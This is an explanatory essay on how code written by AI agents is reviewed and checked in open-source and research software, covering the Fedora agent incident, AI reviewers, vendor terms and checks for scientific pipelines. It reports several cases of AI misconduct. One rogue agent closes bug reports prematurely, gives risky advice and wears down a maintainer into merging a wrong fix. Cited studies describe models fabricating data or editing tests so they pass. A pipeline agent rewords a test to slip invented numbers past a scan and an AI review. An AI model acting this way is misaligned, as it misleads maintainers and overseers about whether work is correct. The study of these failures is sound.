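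The account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself, although its owner didn't maintain the software and couldn't fix it in Fedora. It had closed some reports as soon as it submitted a fix to the original project, before any fix had reached Fedora's users. It had dismissed others as not bugs, in comments that sometimes just repeated the report. In one comment, it confidently blamed a computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver. Williamson thought this advice was difficult to follow and potentially harmful.

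The most serious problem was in Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The agent submitted a fix that Williamson considered wrong. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with one justification after another, which in Williamson's words "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

Williamson first assumed that the account's owner was running the agent, and suggested making it much less autonomous. The owner replied that someone had compromised the account's credentials and that the agent wasn't theirs. Williamson then asked other developers to help find and recheck everything the account had done. Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that Martin Kolman, an Anaconda maintainer, confirmed that the team had reverted the change. But two related pull requests had gone out two days earlier in Anaconda 45.5, and Kolman suggested withdrawing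 that build as a precaution. In June, Joe Brockmeier reported in LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* that the agent had also submitted changes to several other projects, some of which accepted them. By then Fedora had revoked the account's group privileges, but nobody had worked out what the agent was for.

Fedora's AI policy makes the human contributor fully accountable for a contribution. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* points out that the policy didn't help in this case, because the only human it could identify denied any involvement in the agent's activity. Some developers then called for compulsory two-factor login. Fedora had discussed this after the xz backdoor of 2024, without result. It might not have prevented this incident, because much of the activity took place on the bug tracker, which has separate accounts and may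 not support two-factor login.

Shambaugh could point to a rule and close the request without debating the code. The Anaconda maintainer engaged with the submitter's arguments, as a conscientious reviewer should, but each of the submitter's replies took the maintainer time to read and think about and took almost no time to generate. Human contributors can be stubborn too, but they get tired, and reviewers will be less patient next time with a person who wears them down with bad arguments. A project that lets agents contribute probably needs a point at which a reviewer can stop arguing and reject the change.

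### Limiting what people can submit

Maintainers have started to restrict submissions, with mixed results. In January 2026, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. The bounty had attracted a stream of AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Shortly afterwards, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in a conference speech about the poor quality of such reports.

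Two months later Stenberg was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports that were "really good", according to LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026*. The Linux kernel's security team had to recruit more maintainers to keep up with useful reports. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said that his team still had more than 500 potentially exploitable kernel crashes to go through, and that a person had to confirm each one before kernel developers could sort and fix it. A true report can take a maintainer longer to deal with than a false one, because somebody has to repair the fault. Better agents may therefore improve the submissions but still leave reviewers with more work.

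In February 2026, GitHub added settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have write access to the project. This immediately shortens the review queue, but it also shuts out a biologist who finds a bug in an analysis tool and wants to fix it. Research software gets many of its fixes from users like that, and few of them will become collaborators. The settings also don't stop an agent that has taken over a collaborator's account.

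Matplotlib's rule is more selective because it lets in anyone who can explain their change. It takes more work to apply, since maintainers must question contributors and judge their answers, and a contributor could paste the questions into an agent and send back its answers. Williamson's advice in the Fedora case was narrower still. An agent could keep looking for bugs and drafting fixes, but a person who understood the subject should review its work before the agent changed a report's status or told a user what to do.

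### Using AI to review the changes

If people can't keep up, AI might do more of the reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a study by He and colleagues reporting that automated review has already overtaken human review in repositories that have adopted coding agents. Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that inspection by agents will eventually replace human review altogether. Companies differ on whether AI reviewers can approve changes. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every pull request inside the company but do not approve any, while GitHub's reviewing agent can approve them.

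LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 2, 2026* describes a dispute in March among the Linux kernel's memory-management developers over how to use Sashiko's reviews. Roman Gushchin had recently released Sashiko, a system that uses a language model to review kernel patches. Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, was merging sets of patches and then seeing Sashiko list possible problems half a day later. He proposed waiting for its comments before merging and requiring patch authors to respond to them.

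Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer in the same area, thought the tool promising but objected to making its comments compulsory because, in his experience, too many of them were wrong. He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches, and Sashiko couldn't apply two of them to its copy of the code, although they applied to the developers' copy. David Hildenbrand agreed that there were too many false alarms. Gushchin suggested that a false-positive rate of around 20% would be acceptable in a tool that caught most bugs before they were merged.

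Morton argued that Sashiko's comments were worth checking even if only half of them were right, and that it would be a good trade if checking them meant the kernel took in less code but with fewer bugs. Pedro Falcato replied that compulsory AI reviews wouldn't make contributors or maintainers any less stressed.

The developers disagreed about Sashiko's error rate, but greater accuracy wouldn't have settled the argument. If Sashiko makes ten comments on a patch, half of them wrong, and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the author spends two and a half hours to find five real problems. That seems well worth the time for code that runs on most of the world's servers. But the author also has to reply to the five false comments, a maintainer has to read the replies, and Sashiko can review every new version of the patch. Stoakes argued that this work would fall on people who were already overworked.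 Morton's answer was to merge less, which is coherent, though contributors would have to wait longer.

Running the AI reviewer only on request is cheaper. *CI and LLM review on Fedora Forge with Forgejo Actions* describes a Fedora developer's set-up that starts an AI review when a pull request receives a particular label. The reviews are wordy and fairly expensive, and if they ran automatically, strangers could run up the developer's bill by repeatedly editing a pull request.

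Evidence on how well AI reviewers work alone is discouraging but hard to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 agent pull requests and found that maintainers merged 45.20% of those with comments only from AI reviewers, against 68.37% of those with comments only from people. For 12 of the 13 AI review tools, less than 60% of the feedback was useful on average. The gap in merge rates doesn't show that AI review causes rejection, because maintainers may ignore unpromising requests, leaving them with only AI comments. Stenberg's experience with security reports suggests that the tools have also improved since these pull requests were reviewed.

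An AI reviewer might well have caught the survey error, since a rule that drops a tenth of the records is easy to spot in a diff if one looks for it. But someone who knows the survey would still have to decide whether the people in those records belong in the figure.

### Whether it matters who submitted the code

MJ Rathbun's post argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. Rathbun was a poor advocate for this view, but many programmers share it, and there is a good case for it. A program behaves the same way whoever wrote it. Reviewers who go by reputation can approve a respected colleague's mistake and reject a stranger's good fix. If Codex's changes really do need reverting half as often as people's, a rule against them could leave a project with worse software. One reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel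 by rejecting the change because its performance benefits were weak, not because of who wrote it.

For some changes, a maintainer can probably learn most of what matters from the code. This is the case when an agent fixes a crash that anyone can reproduce and supplies a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

Reviewers ask questions because they usually can't judge all of a change's quality by reading it. The survey update would look fine as code, but it is wrong because of who lacks a postcode, which the diff doesn't show. A reviewer would need someone who knows the data, or who will find out and can be trusted to report honestly. Code also needs maintenance after a project merges it. When a user reports a wrong result a year later, the project needs a person who remembers the reasoning or will take the time to reconstruct it. An agent's operator might do this, but nobody could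 find MJ Rathbun's operator until they chose to come forward.

A maintainer has good reason to ask who will answer for a change, especially when its errors would go unnoticed. That person needs to understand the change, be reachable afterwards, and have some standing that they would lose by being careless, but they need not have written the code or use a legal name. A maintainer can also take on this role by merging an agent's work and agreeing to look after it. This is reasonable for a small fix, but much less reasonable to expect of a volunteer with fifty such requests waiting.

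The Fedora case showed that the name on an account doesn't establish who is responsible for a change. The Anaconda maintainer had good reason to think a known contributor was responsible for the fix, and so may have been more patient with the arguments for it. Two-factor login would make such impersonation harder. Asking a submitter to explain a risky change on a call, or through another channel the project already trusts, would make it harder still, though few volunteer projects would have time to do that often.

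## What tool contracts and platform records say about who must check

An agent's change is subject to more than the project's own rules. The institute that runs the survey API also has a contract with the company that supplies its agent, and the platform that hosts its code may block a merge until certain checks are done. Together, the contract and the platform's settings ought to show who should have noticed the missing postcodes, but in practice they often don't match.

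### What users agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers generally gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, tells users they own the output and "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, make users responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use".

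A good argument for this arrangement is that the institute knows or can find out who lacks a postcode in a particular health survey, while the provider of the coding agent does not know. The institute also decides what the agent works on and whether to use the result.

But Treude points out that the documents treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. A programmer who accepts one suggested line has the same duty as an institute that leaves an agent to rewrite a data pipeline overnight, although the rewrite is much harder to check. Providers also rarely mention these duties in the product, so many developers will have seen them only when they created an account.

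### What the platform can enforce

On GitHub, an administrator can protect a branch, usually the main version of the code, by setting conditions a pull request must meet before anyone merges it. The administrator might require one or more approvals or a passing status check (an automated test or scan).

Someone can add code to a pull request after a reviewer has approved it, so GitHub's *About protected branches* recommends that projects worried about this cancel old approvals when new commits arrive. GitHub also has a rule for its own coding agent. If a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked the agent for the change doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This addresses the problem that an agent's operator is usually its only reviewer, but it helps only projects that require approvals and have a second person available.

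### One change at nine steps

Treude proposed tying responsibility to particular steps in the work, and Farrag and Saber have since tried this. They archived 121 documents (107 without duplicates). Their findings cover what companies had published by 16 August 2026. The collection includes documentation for four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and for GitHub's platform controls, as well as 18 policy documents from seven providers. Cursor has since become Grok Build.

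They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merge, and deployment (putting the software into use). They then looked for five things:

- **Authority:** who may take the step.
- **Execution:** who took it, and under what recorded identity.
- **Verification:** who must check, and whether anything enforces the check.
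- **Consequence:** whether the provider or the user is responsible for the output.
- **Record:** what evidence of the step remains.

The contracts have no separate rules for the nine events, so the authors recorded consequence once for each provider. The table shows their findings on merging an agent's pull request.

| Agent | Check before the merge | User's duty to check, in the terms |
|---|---|---|
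| Copilot | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | Stated for individuals; none found for volume-licence customers |
| Claude Code | In auto mode, a block on merging anything no person has approved; otherwise, advice to review | Stated for consumers and businesses |
| Devin | Advice that a person review the change | None found |
| Cursor | An agent can approve changes up to a chosen level of risk | Stated |

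Some of these protections cover less than they appear to. GitHub's desktop app has an "agent merge" option that lets a user tell an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the platform's rules allow. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to decide which actions to block, and a person can approve a blocked action by hand. Auto mode is the starting mode for some subscribers but not for enterprise accounts or unattended runs, so an institute that ran the agent unsupervised every night would not have this protection by default.

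### Whether a check is compulsory, and who performs it

Governance frameworks often put human oversight on a single scale, from close supervision to none. Cursor's approval agent didn't fit on such a scale, so Farrag and Saber asked separately whether the product can go ahead without the check and whether a person performs it.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory** | Required approval by a reviewer | Cursor's approval agent; required automated tests |
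| **Optional** | Advice to read a change before merging | Automatic comments from an AI reviewer |

A person who is required to check an agent's work may not check it carefully. When Copilot changes code, for example, GitHub by default waits for a person to click a button before running the project's automated jobs, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub advises people to inspect the code first, but they can click the button without doing so. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn this step off because it slowed down testing (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

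Most compulsory checks are similarly optional for the project as a whole. Of the 15 that Farrag and Saber list, 13 are checks that a customer can turn on or off or may be able to bypass. Farrag and Saber inferred the default setting for nine of the 15 because the vendor didn't state it. An institute can't assume that any of these checks is on by default.

### Two mismatches between products and terms

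The clearest mismatch is at Cursor, where users are responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions and bear all the risks of using them under the *Terms of Service*. The company limits its own liability to $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. Cursor added the wording about risk in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

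Yet Cursor also sells an agent that evaluates changes. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent scores the risk of a pull request, considers the customer's policies and the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers, and can approve the change if the risk is low enough. It won't approve if those reviewers report a problem that needs a person. But if a reviewer hasn't started on the latest commit, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings. Cursor cautions that the product "does not replace a full code review".

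Farrag and Saber describe the agent as applying criteria that the user set earlier. But Cursor supplies default criteria to customers who write none of their own, and any member on its Team plan can change the configuration. A laboratory could therefore be responsible for an evaluation that Cursor's agent performed largely by Cursor's standards, after a junior member had changed the settings.

Farrag and Saber acknowledge that this isn't a contradiction. People often delegate a task and remain responsible for it, as an institute would if it hired a contractor to review its code. But the approval doesn't show whether anyone at the laboratory evaluated the change. An organisation that has signed its own master agreement with Cursor follows that agreement instead of these terms.

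GitHub advertises an agent that creates branches, writes commits and opens pull requests, but its terms define AI output as "responses and suggestions, including code or other material". The closest GitHub comes to a rule for software that acts is a provision on machine accounts, which people set up for automated tasks. It makes the account's owner ultimately responsible for what the account does.

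GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review and test output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched that cover volume-licence customers, who may well run the most agents. Anthropic states the duty to businesses too, and Sourcegraph, another provider, includes it in AI terms only 647 words long, so the omission may not be explained by business contracts leaving such matters to general commercial law. Farrag and Saber did not collect the Microsoft terms to which GitHub's agreement refers, and a customer may have a legal duty that no contract mentions. Still, a researcher with a personal subscription may have promised in writing to test the agent's code when a colleague on the university's licence has not.

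### No record that anyone did the checking

Across all four agents and nine events, Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show a user had done the checking the terms require. The records show that someone opened, approved or merged a pull request, but not what that person examined.

Some records of the agent's own work are quite good. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot signs its commits, lists the person who started the task as co-author, and links each commit to a log of the session. An investigator could use that log to find out when the agent decided to drop records without postcodes, but not whether the reviewer noticed.

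The record of the review is less detailed. GitHub's audit log, which organisations use to trace activity, has a field for whether an agent took an action. But for a submitted review, the documented fields don't distinguish an approval from a comment, and the entry disappears after 180 days. An investigator could usually still find who approved a change on the pull request's page, which also lists reviews and doesn't expire with the log, but not what that person had checked. Farrag and Saber therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed a change seven months earlier.

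The study is a preprint about what companies publish, so it can't show how teams behave or whether a missing record has harmed anyone. A tool may also enforce a check that its documentation omits.

A second person independently classified the main checks, and agreed with the first on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a check was compulsory and 11 of 12 about who performed it. The authors report these results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

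κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the first question, the two coders would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance, so κ = (0.92 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), which is 0.81 when calculated from the unrounded figures. For the second question, κ was 0.75. Both scores are high, but the coders made so few decisions that the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.44 to 1.00 and from 0.28 to 1.00. Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot can't merge its own work. The second coder was right that the quoted rule wasn't in the archive, because the address listed for that page led to an error.

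The re-test of the study's negative findings is more worrying. The study had made eight claims that a vendor's documentation lacked something, and later readers found the supposedly missing material in five cases. The finding about checking records also claims that something is missing, though it wasn't one of the eight. Two people read the agents' documentation in full without finding such a record, but the study suggests weighing this finding against how many of those eight claims were wrong. The finding is probably right about GitHub's approvals, whose fields are easy to inspect, but one overlooked page could refute the broader claim.

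### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

A fuller record would be of little use if reviewers had no time to review. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this will happen wherever agents produce changes faster than people can understand them. They call the result a responsibility vacuum because whoever approves a change can no longer understand it.

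Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which changes need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly check them. Suppose an engineer has two hours a day for reviews and needs half an hour to understand each change, so that H is four a day. If agents submit 24 changes a day and the engineer must review them all, each gets five minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some ratio of G to H, reviewers stop basing their decisions on the code and approve whatever has passed its automated tests, which they call ritual review. If the change later fails, the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

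Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests makes matters worse because busy reviewers will look at the test results instead of the code. This seems too pessimistic. A test that compared the number of survey records before and after each update would have flagged the loss of 1,000 people, and the engineer could have spent the five minutes on that. Whether extra tests distract or help reviewers probably depends on what the tests check. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on this and don't estimate the ratio at which review breaks down.

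Their argument also assumes that the organisation values speed over careful review and insists on individual approvals. Otherwise, the engineer could review four changes properly and leave 20 waiting. Reviewing fewer changes is the first of their three remedies, but it gives up much of the benefit of using agents. The second is to make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system instead of each change. The third is to let software approve changes and have the organisation accept liability for the results.

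The second remedy suits research infrastructure best. One person could answer for the survey API's figures, compare them with earlier releases, and investigate a fall from 12.0% to 10.4% without reading every line of code. That person would need the power to stop a release, or they would be blamed for publishing errors they could not prevent.

### What agents have changed

There is a strong case that agents have changed very little about how code changes are checked. A colleague's approval has never shown that they read the code, and reviewers missed plenty of bugs before agents existed. Software has also been merging changes for years. Many projects use bots that merge minor dependency updates as soon as the tests pass, without anyone reading them.

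Farrag and Saber accept most of this. They consider it new for the same software to assess a particular change and then issue an approval that can count like a person's. Older bots approved changes by fixed rules, such as whether an update was minor, without assessing the code. Automated tests assessed the code but didn't issue approvals.

The difference matters most after something goes wrong. If a colleague had approved the survey update, the institute could at least ask whether they had noticed the postcode rule, but the person who set an approval agent's risk limit may never have seen the change. It may also be unclear whether an agent was involved, because a Cursor automation runs under the login of the person who configured it until the team moves it to a shared account.

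In August 2026, Cursor's was the only such product in the study. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approvals could count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. The September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot may also approve those. If so, one company's software could write, review and approve the same change.

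Smaller companies offer approval agents too. Greptile's *Auto approve PRs* describes one that approves a change only if its own review gives a perfect score and the risk is within the customer's limit. cubic's *Auto approval* describes an agent whose findings stop blocking approval once someone replies that they are wrong. Those who can reply include the pull request's author and bots such as coding agents. The agent in the Fedora case needed a string of arguments to wear down a maintainer, but a single reply might be enough to remove an objection from cubic's agent.

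### A better record, and what it would cost

Software could automate much of the work of keeping better records, and none of the following proposals would take up a reviewer's time. Treude suggests keeping the prompts, the agent's actions and the model version, with a trail from the finished code back to the steps that produced it. Farrag and Saber want the audit log to separate approvals from comments and to show whether the same party wrote and approved a change. They also want providers to list every mode in which their product approves or runs code without confirmation, and to state what the user must do in each.

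Recording what the reviewer checked is harder because reading leaves no trace. The reviewer would have to write a note, such as "record count fell by 1,000; survey team confirmed this is correct". A reviewer of the survey update couldn't honestly have written that without discovering the error, so asking reviewers a specific question can prompt a check as well as document it. GitHub now lets users give a reason when they dismiss one of Copilot's review comments, which is a small step toward this kind of record.

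If each note took three minutes, a maintainer with 50 pull requests would spend two and a half hours writing them. Many maintainers would soon paste the same sentence each time or ask an agent to write it. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that a compulsory note proves only that someone complied with the rule. A project could reduce both problems by requiring notes only for changes that might alter a scientific result. But someone would have to identify those changes, and the survey update looked like routine cleaning.

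Detailed notes could also make reviewers easier to blame. A volunteer who writes "I checked the missing records" has made a specific claim that may be wrong, while one who only clicks "approve" has not. Unless projects treat honest mistakes leniently, careful volunteers may stop reviewing.

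## Checking research software and analyses written by agents

A hurried reviewer can learn more from a good automated test than from five minutes of reading. The test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The right answer is easy to find for an online shop, because anyone can add up a basket by hand. But scientists often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with. Errors in scientific code can also be silent, like the one in the survey API.

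Researchers can partly get around this by testing for properties that any right answer should have. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, lists several. A program should give the same result when it runs twice, and when someone splits the input and combines the parts afterwards. Its results should agree with those of trusted routines and fall within sensible limits. A programmer can also hide a known signal in made-up data and see whether the program finds it. These tests catch many mistakes, but a program that is consistently wrong can still pass them.

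### An error that lasted 15 years

Shared research software had serious silent errors long before agents. Researchers using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divide the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes and look for clusters of neighbouring cubes that seem more active during a task. Some clusters appear by chance, so the software calculates how large a cluster must be before they should believe it. Researchers usually set this limit so that only 5% of analyses with no real effect would report a cluster.

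In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the three most popular fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed random groups of them as if they had been performing a task, so any task-related activity the software reported was a false positive. Across about three million such analyses, the false positive rate should have been 5%, but it reached 70% with some settings.

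The main cause was an assumption about how signals in neighbouring parts of the brain are related. The packages applied it as intended, but it didn't fit real brains. The team also found a programming bug in AFNI that had gone unnoticed for 15 years and made clusters look more significant than they were. AFNI's developers fixed it in 2015. Eklund and colleagues first wrote that their results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, but they withdrew that figure. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 were at serious risk.

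A careful reader of AFNI's code might have found the bug, but reading the code would not have shown that the assumption was false. The team found the problem by using real data for which they knew the right answer. An agent that rewrote one of these packages to match its old output exactly, the check Ewels used for RustQC, would have copied the errors too.

### How researchers check AI-written code

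O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program, nearly all at US universities. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts.

About 53% of these mentioned running the code. Respondents also looked at the output (23%), read the code (19%) or looked at a plot (16%). Only 7.5% compared the output with a known or earlier result, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% asked another person to check. These figures are minimums, because people may not have written down everything they did. More than a quarter of the respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of code.

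Whether running the code is a sufficient check depends on the task. A researcher who asks for blue bars in a chart can check the result by looking at it. But the most common task was data handling, such as cleaning and merging datasets, where a mistake usually doesn't show in the output. O'Brien and colleagues write that "it ran" establishes little in such cases. Yet 26 of the 121 accounts of data handling mentioned no check beyond running the code, which the faulty survey update would have passed.

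Some respondents did much better. One made two small data files with answers that were easy to work out and ran the code on them. Another compared the results with the output of earlier versions of the same pipeline. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the value of a check depends on whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI tool. A hand calculation or a colleague's review does this, but asking the same tool to explain its code does not.

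Respondents' confidence in their own checking had no detectable relationship with which checks they reported, or how many. It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). They may have left checks out of their accounts, or trust in the tool may have partly replaced checking. Either way, a researcher's stated confidence in code is poor evidence that they checked it well.

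The survey ran in July and August 2025 and, according to the paper, describes a period that has already passed. Most respondents used chatbots, 62% of them mainly ChatGPT, and only seven named the agent Claude Code as their main tool. Someone who copies code from a chatbot at least has it on the screen. An agent can edit the files, run them, fix the errors and write its own tests while the researcher does something else. The researcher then has to judge whether the agent chose the right tests, which requires much the same knowledge as choosing them.

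### The PROOF Ladder

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, the astronomer Barnes (2026) proposes the six-level PROOF Ladder as a way for researchers to tell others how closely they controlled an agent's work. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability.

| Level | What the project must have | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
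| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, consistent files, and tests that ideally cover at least 95% of the code | Any public release |
| 2. Published | Public data and a full statement of how the researchers used and controlled AI | Instructions for reproducing the results |
| 3. Reproducible | Those instructions, and the authors' statement that they have followed them successfully | Some raw data; a public record of the AI's work |
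| 4. Traceable | All raw data, the history of every file, the prompts, and a log of what people did themselves | Results from a different agent |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with at least one other agent that agrees within limits set in advance | Confirmation by anyone outside the team |
| 6. Attested | Public statements by independent researchers that they regenerated the results too | Proof that the results are true |

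Few published systems could be checked thoroughly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks. The developers of 83% of them had released the code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that others would need to reproduce a run.

Barnes also built vaibify, a program that helps researchers reach Level 3. It keeps agents in a container, a sealed-off environment where they can reach only approved files, and divides a project into steps. Every five seconds, it checks whether any files have changed. If step 8 uses step 2's output and an agent rewrites the script for step 2 after the researcher has approved step 8, vaibify marks step 8 as out of date and warns the researcher. It also compares new numbers with saved ones. A person must approve every step, but vaibify puts no conditions on that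 approval, so a researcher can approve a step without looking at it.

Barnes also recommends testing the tests. A programmer deliberately breaks the code, perhaps by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and checks whether any test fails. Most programmers call this mutation testing, but Barnes prefers "falsification test". The technique is especially useful when one agent writes both the code and its tests, because a test that passes whatever the code does looks like a good one until someone breaks the code.

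Barnes says the ladder doesn't measure whether a result is accurate. At Level 3, other researchers could rerun the survey API's new code and get the same incorrect 10.4% every time. Level 5 might expose the error if another agent kept the people without postcodes. But that agent would work from the published description, and if it said "we removed incomplete records", the agent would probably remove them too. The saved numbers at Level 1 would be more useful here, because the new 10.4% wouldn't match the saved 12.0%.

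Agents wrote all of vaibify, including an interface in JavaScript, a language Barnes doesn't know. More than 16,000 unit tests cover about 95% of the Python code, and about 3,000 falsification tests check those tests. Barnes has lost most of the early prompts, so vaibify would fall short of Level 4. Barnes concedes that nobody yet knows whether checking an agent's analysis to this standard takes less work than doing the analysis without an agent.

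### A pipeline that writes its own tools

Zhou's pipeline, auto_research, analyses observations from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays (the direction in which the waves oscillate). When the agents need a tool that doesn't exist, one of them writes it, and later analyses can use it too.

Zhou had good reason to build in strict checks. In an experiment Zhou cites, Yang and colleagues gave seven models tasks with missing or insufficient data. Even when the models could report failure, they produced synthetic data in 55.6% of runs, though they nearly always disclosed it. Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a correct solution would fail. The strongest model passed the tests in 54% of these tasks, sometimes by changing the tests.

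In auto_research, a new tool goes through seven automatic checks. Among other things, they confirm that the tool's tests pass, that running the tests twice gives the same result, and that the pipeline has recorded the numbers the tool returns. A scan also looks for 35 phrases that often accompany invented data. Then a model from a different provider reviews the code and tests against the original request. The agents cannot edit the programs that run these checks.

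A person decides whether to move an accepted tool to the trusted version of the toolkit. However, the agents can use the tool before that decision, so a result may depend on code that nobody has read.

To measure how well the checks work, Zhou planted 65 defects in the toolkit. The automatic checks stopped 18, the AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47, and one got through. Nineteen of the defects made a tool return wrong results. The automatic checks stopped the four that the tool's own tests exposed and none of the 15 that the tests missed, so passing the tests was little evidence that a tool worked correctly unless someone had chosen the right tests.

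The AI reviewer's record is impressive but probably overstates how well it detects errors. Eleven of the planted errors were based on objections it had raised during earlier analyses, so it was already known to notice mistakes of those kinds. It also rejected 40 of the 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Most of those objections identified real weaknesses, usually in the tests, but dealing with them still took time and money. If one in ten changes reaching this reviewer were defective, it would reject about 62 out of every 100, and only about ten of those rejections would involve a defect. This is tolerable here because another agent does the rework, but a volunteer maintainer would probably start ignoring the reviewer.

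An agent can satisfy a check without fixing the underlying problem. In one incident, the lead agent had ruled that tests must never generate data, but later told the coding agent to add a test with hand-picked numbers. A scan rejected the word "synthetic" in the test file. The coding agent reworded the text, and the test passed both the scan and an AI review with the made-up numbers still in it.

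Zhou also asked the pipeline to reproduce published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values to within three standard errors, a common measure of statistical uncertainty, so each result looked acceptable alone. But the ten values for polarisation strength were all lower than the published ones, a problem that was visible only when the results were considered together. The pipeline reported this pattern but did not find its cause. In a separate paper, Zhou and other researchers traced it to the way the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

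Every number in the pipeline's reports must come from a recorded tool output, the original request or a stated place in a cited paper. This rule makes it much harder for an agent to invent a result, but it can't show that a number is right, as Zhou acknowledges. For example, the survey API's 10.4% would satisfy the rule because the code produced it.

The closest parallel to the survey error was in code that a person had written. An indexing mistake in a function from the trusted toolkit dropped all the data from one of the satellite's three detectors. A person noticed it, and an agent fixed it and added a test to stop it from coming back. The pipeline's checks apply to new and changed tools, so they did not cover a mistake already in the toolkit.

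### What journals and review groups require

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software after volunteers review the software in public. Every submission must state whether the authors used generative AI, whereas Fedora asks contributors to disclose only significant use. JOSS authors who used it must name the tools and versions and say where they used them and what the tools did. They must also confirm that people "thoroughly reviewed, modified, and validated" all the AI-generated content and made the main design decisions. JOSS treats an incomplete or inaccurate disclosure as an ethical violation and may reject the paper or notify the authors' institution.

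JOSS lets reviewers use AI for small jobs such as checking grammar or understanding the code, but people must make all the judgements about quality and originality. This keeps someone answerable for the decision, although JOSS has no obvious way to tell whether a reviewer has followed the rule.

In January 2026 JOSS also changed what it publishes. It had required roughly three months of one person's work, and editors had usually flagged submissions under 1,000 lines of code. Smith explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that AI tools can now sometimes produce three months' worth of code in three days, or even three hours. Editors now look for evidence of research impact, thoughtful design and good open-source practice. A project developed in private needs at least six months of public history before submission.

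The new criteria are better for identifying software that deserves academic credit than for identifying software that gives correct answers. A longer public history gives users more time to find mistakes, but many thousands of researchers had used the fMRI packages for years before anyone properly measured their false positives.

rOpenSci, which reviews packages for the statistical language R, decided not to narrow its scope because many authors come to it for advice at an early stage. According to rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI*, authors must describe how they used AI and affirm that they have carefully reviewed everything it generated. In April 2026, mpadge (2026), in *start policy updates on ai tool usage*, proposed more detailed guidance, which was still a draft in June. As a rule of thumb, rOpenSci would expect more documentation the more the authors had used AI, including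 records of how the software developed.

*Navigating LLMs in Open Source* (Wasser, Brown and colleagues, 2025) sets out the policy of pyOpenSci, a similar group for Python. Authors must disclose AI use in the project's main description file and at the top of the relevant code files, and explain what human review they did. This is more useful to later users than a statement in a paper because the information stays with the code.

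rOpenSci worries that volunteer reviewers could end up thinking harder about a package than its authors did. pyOpenSci tells authors not to leave the first review of generated code to volunteers, who can't keep up with it, though authors may not be able to keep up either.

### Whether authors can truthfully confirm a thorough review

If an agent writes a package of 50,000 lines, an author who reads 300 lines an hour would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read it once. Few authors will do this if the agent wrote the package over a weekend. They would also have to reread any part that the agent later rewrote.

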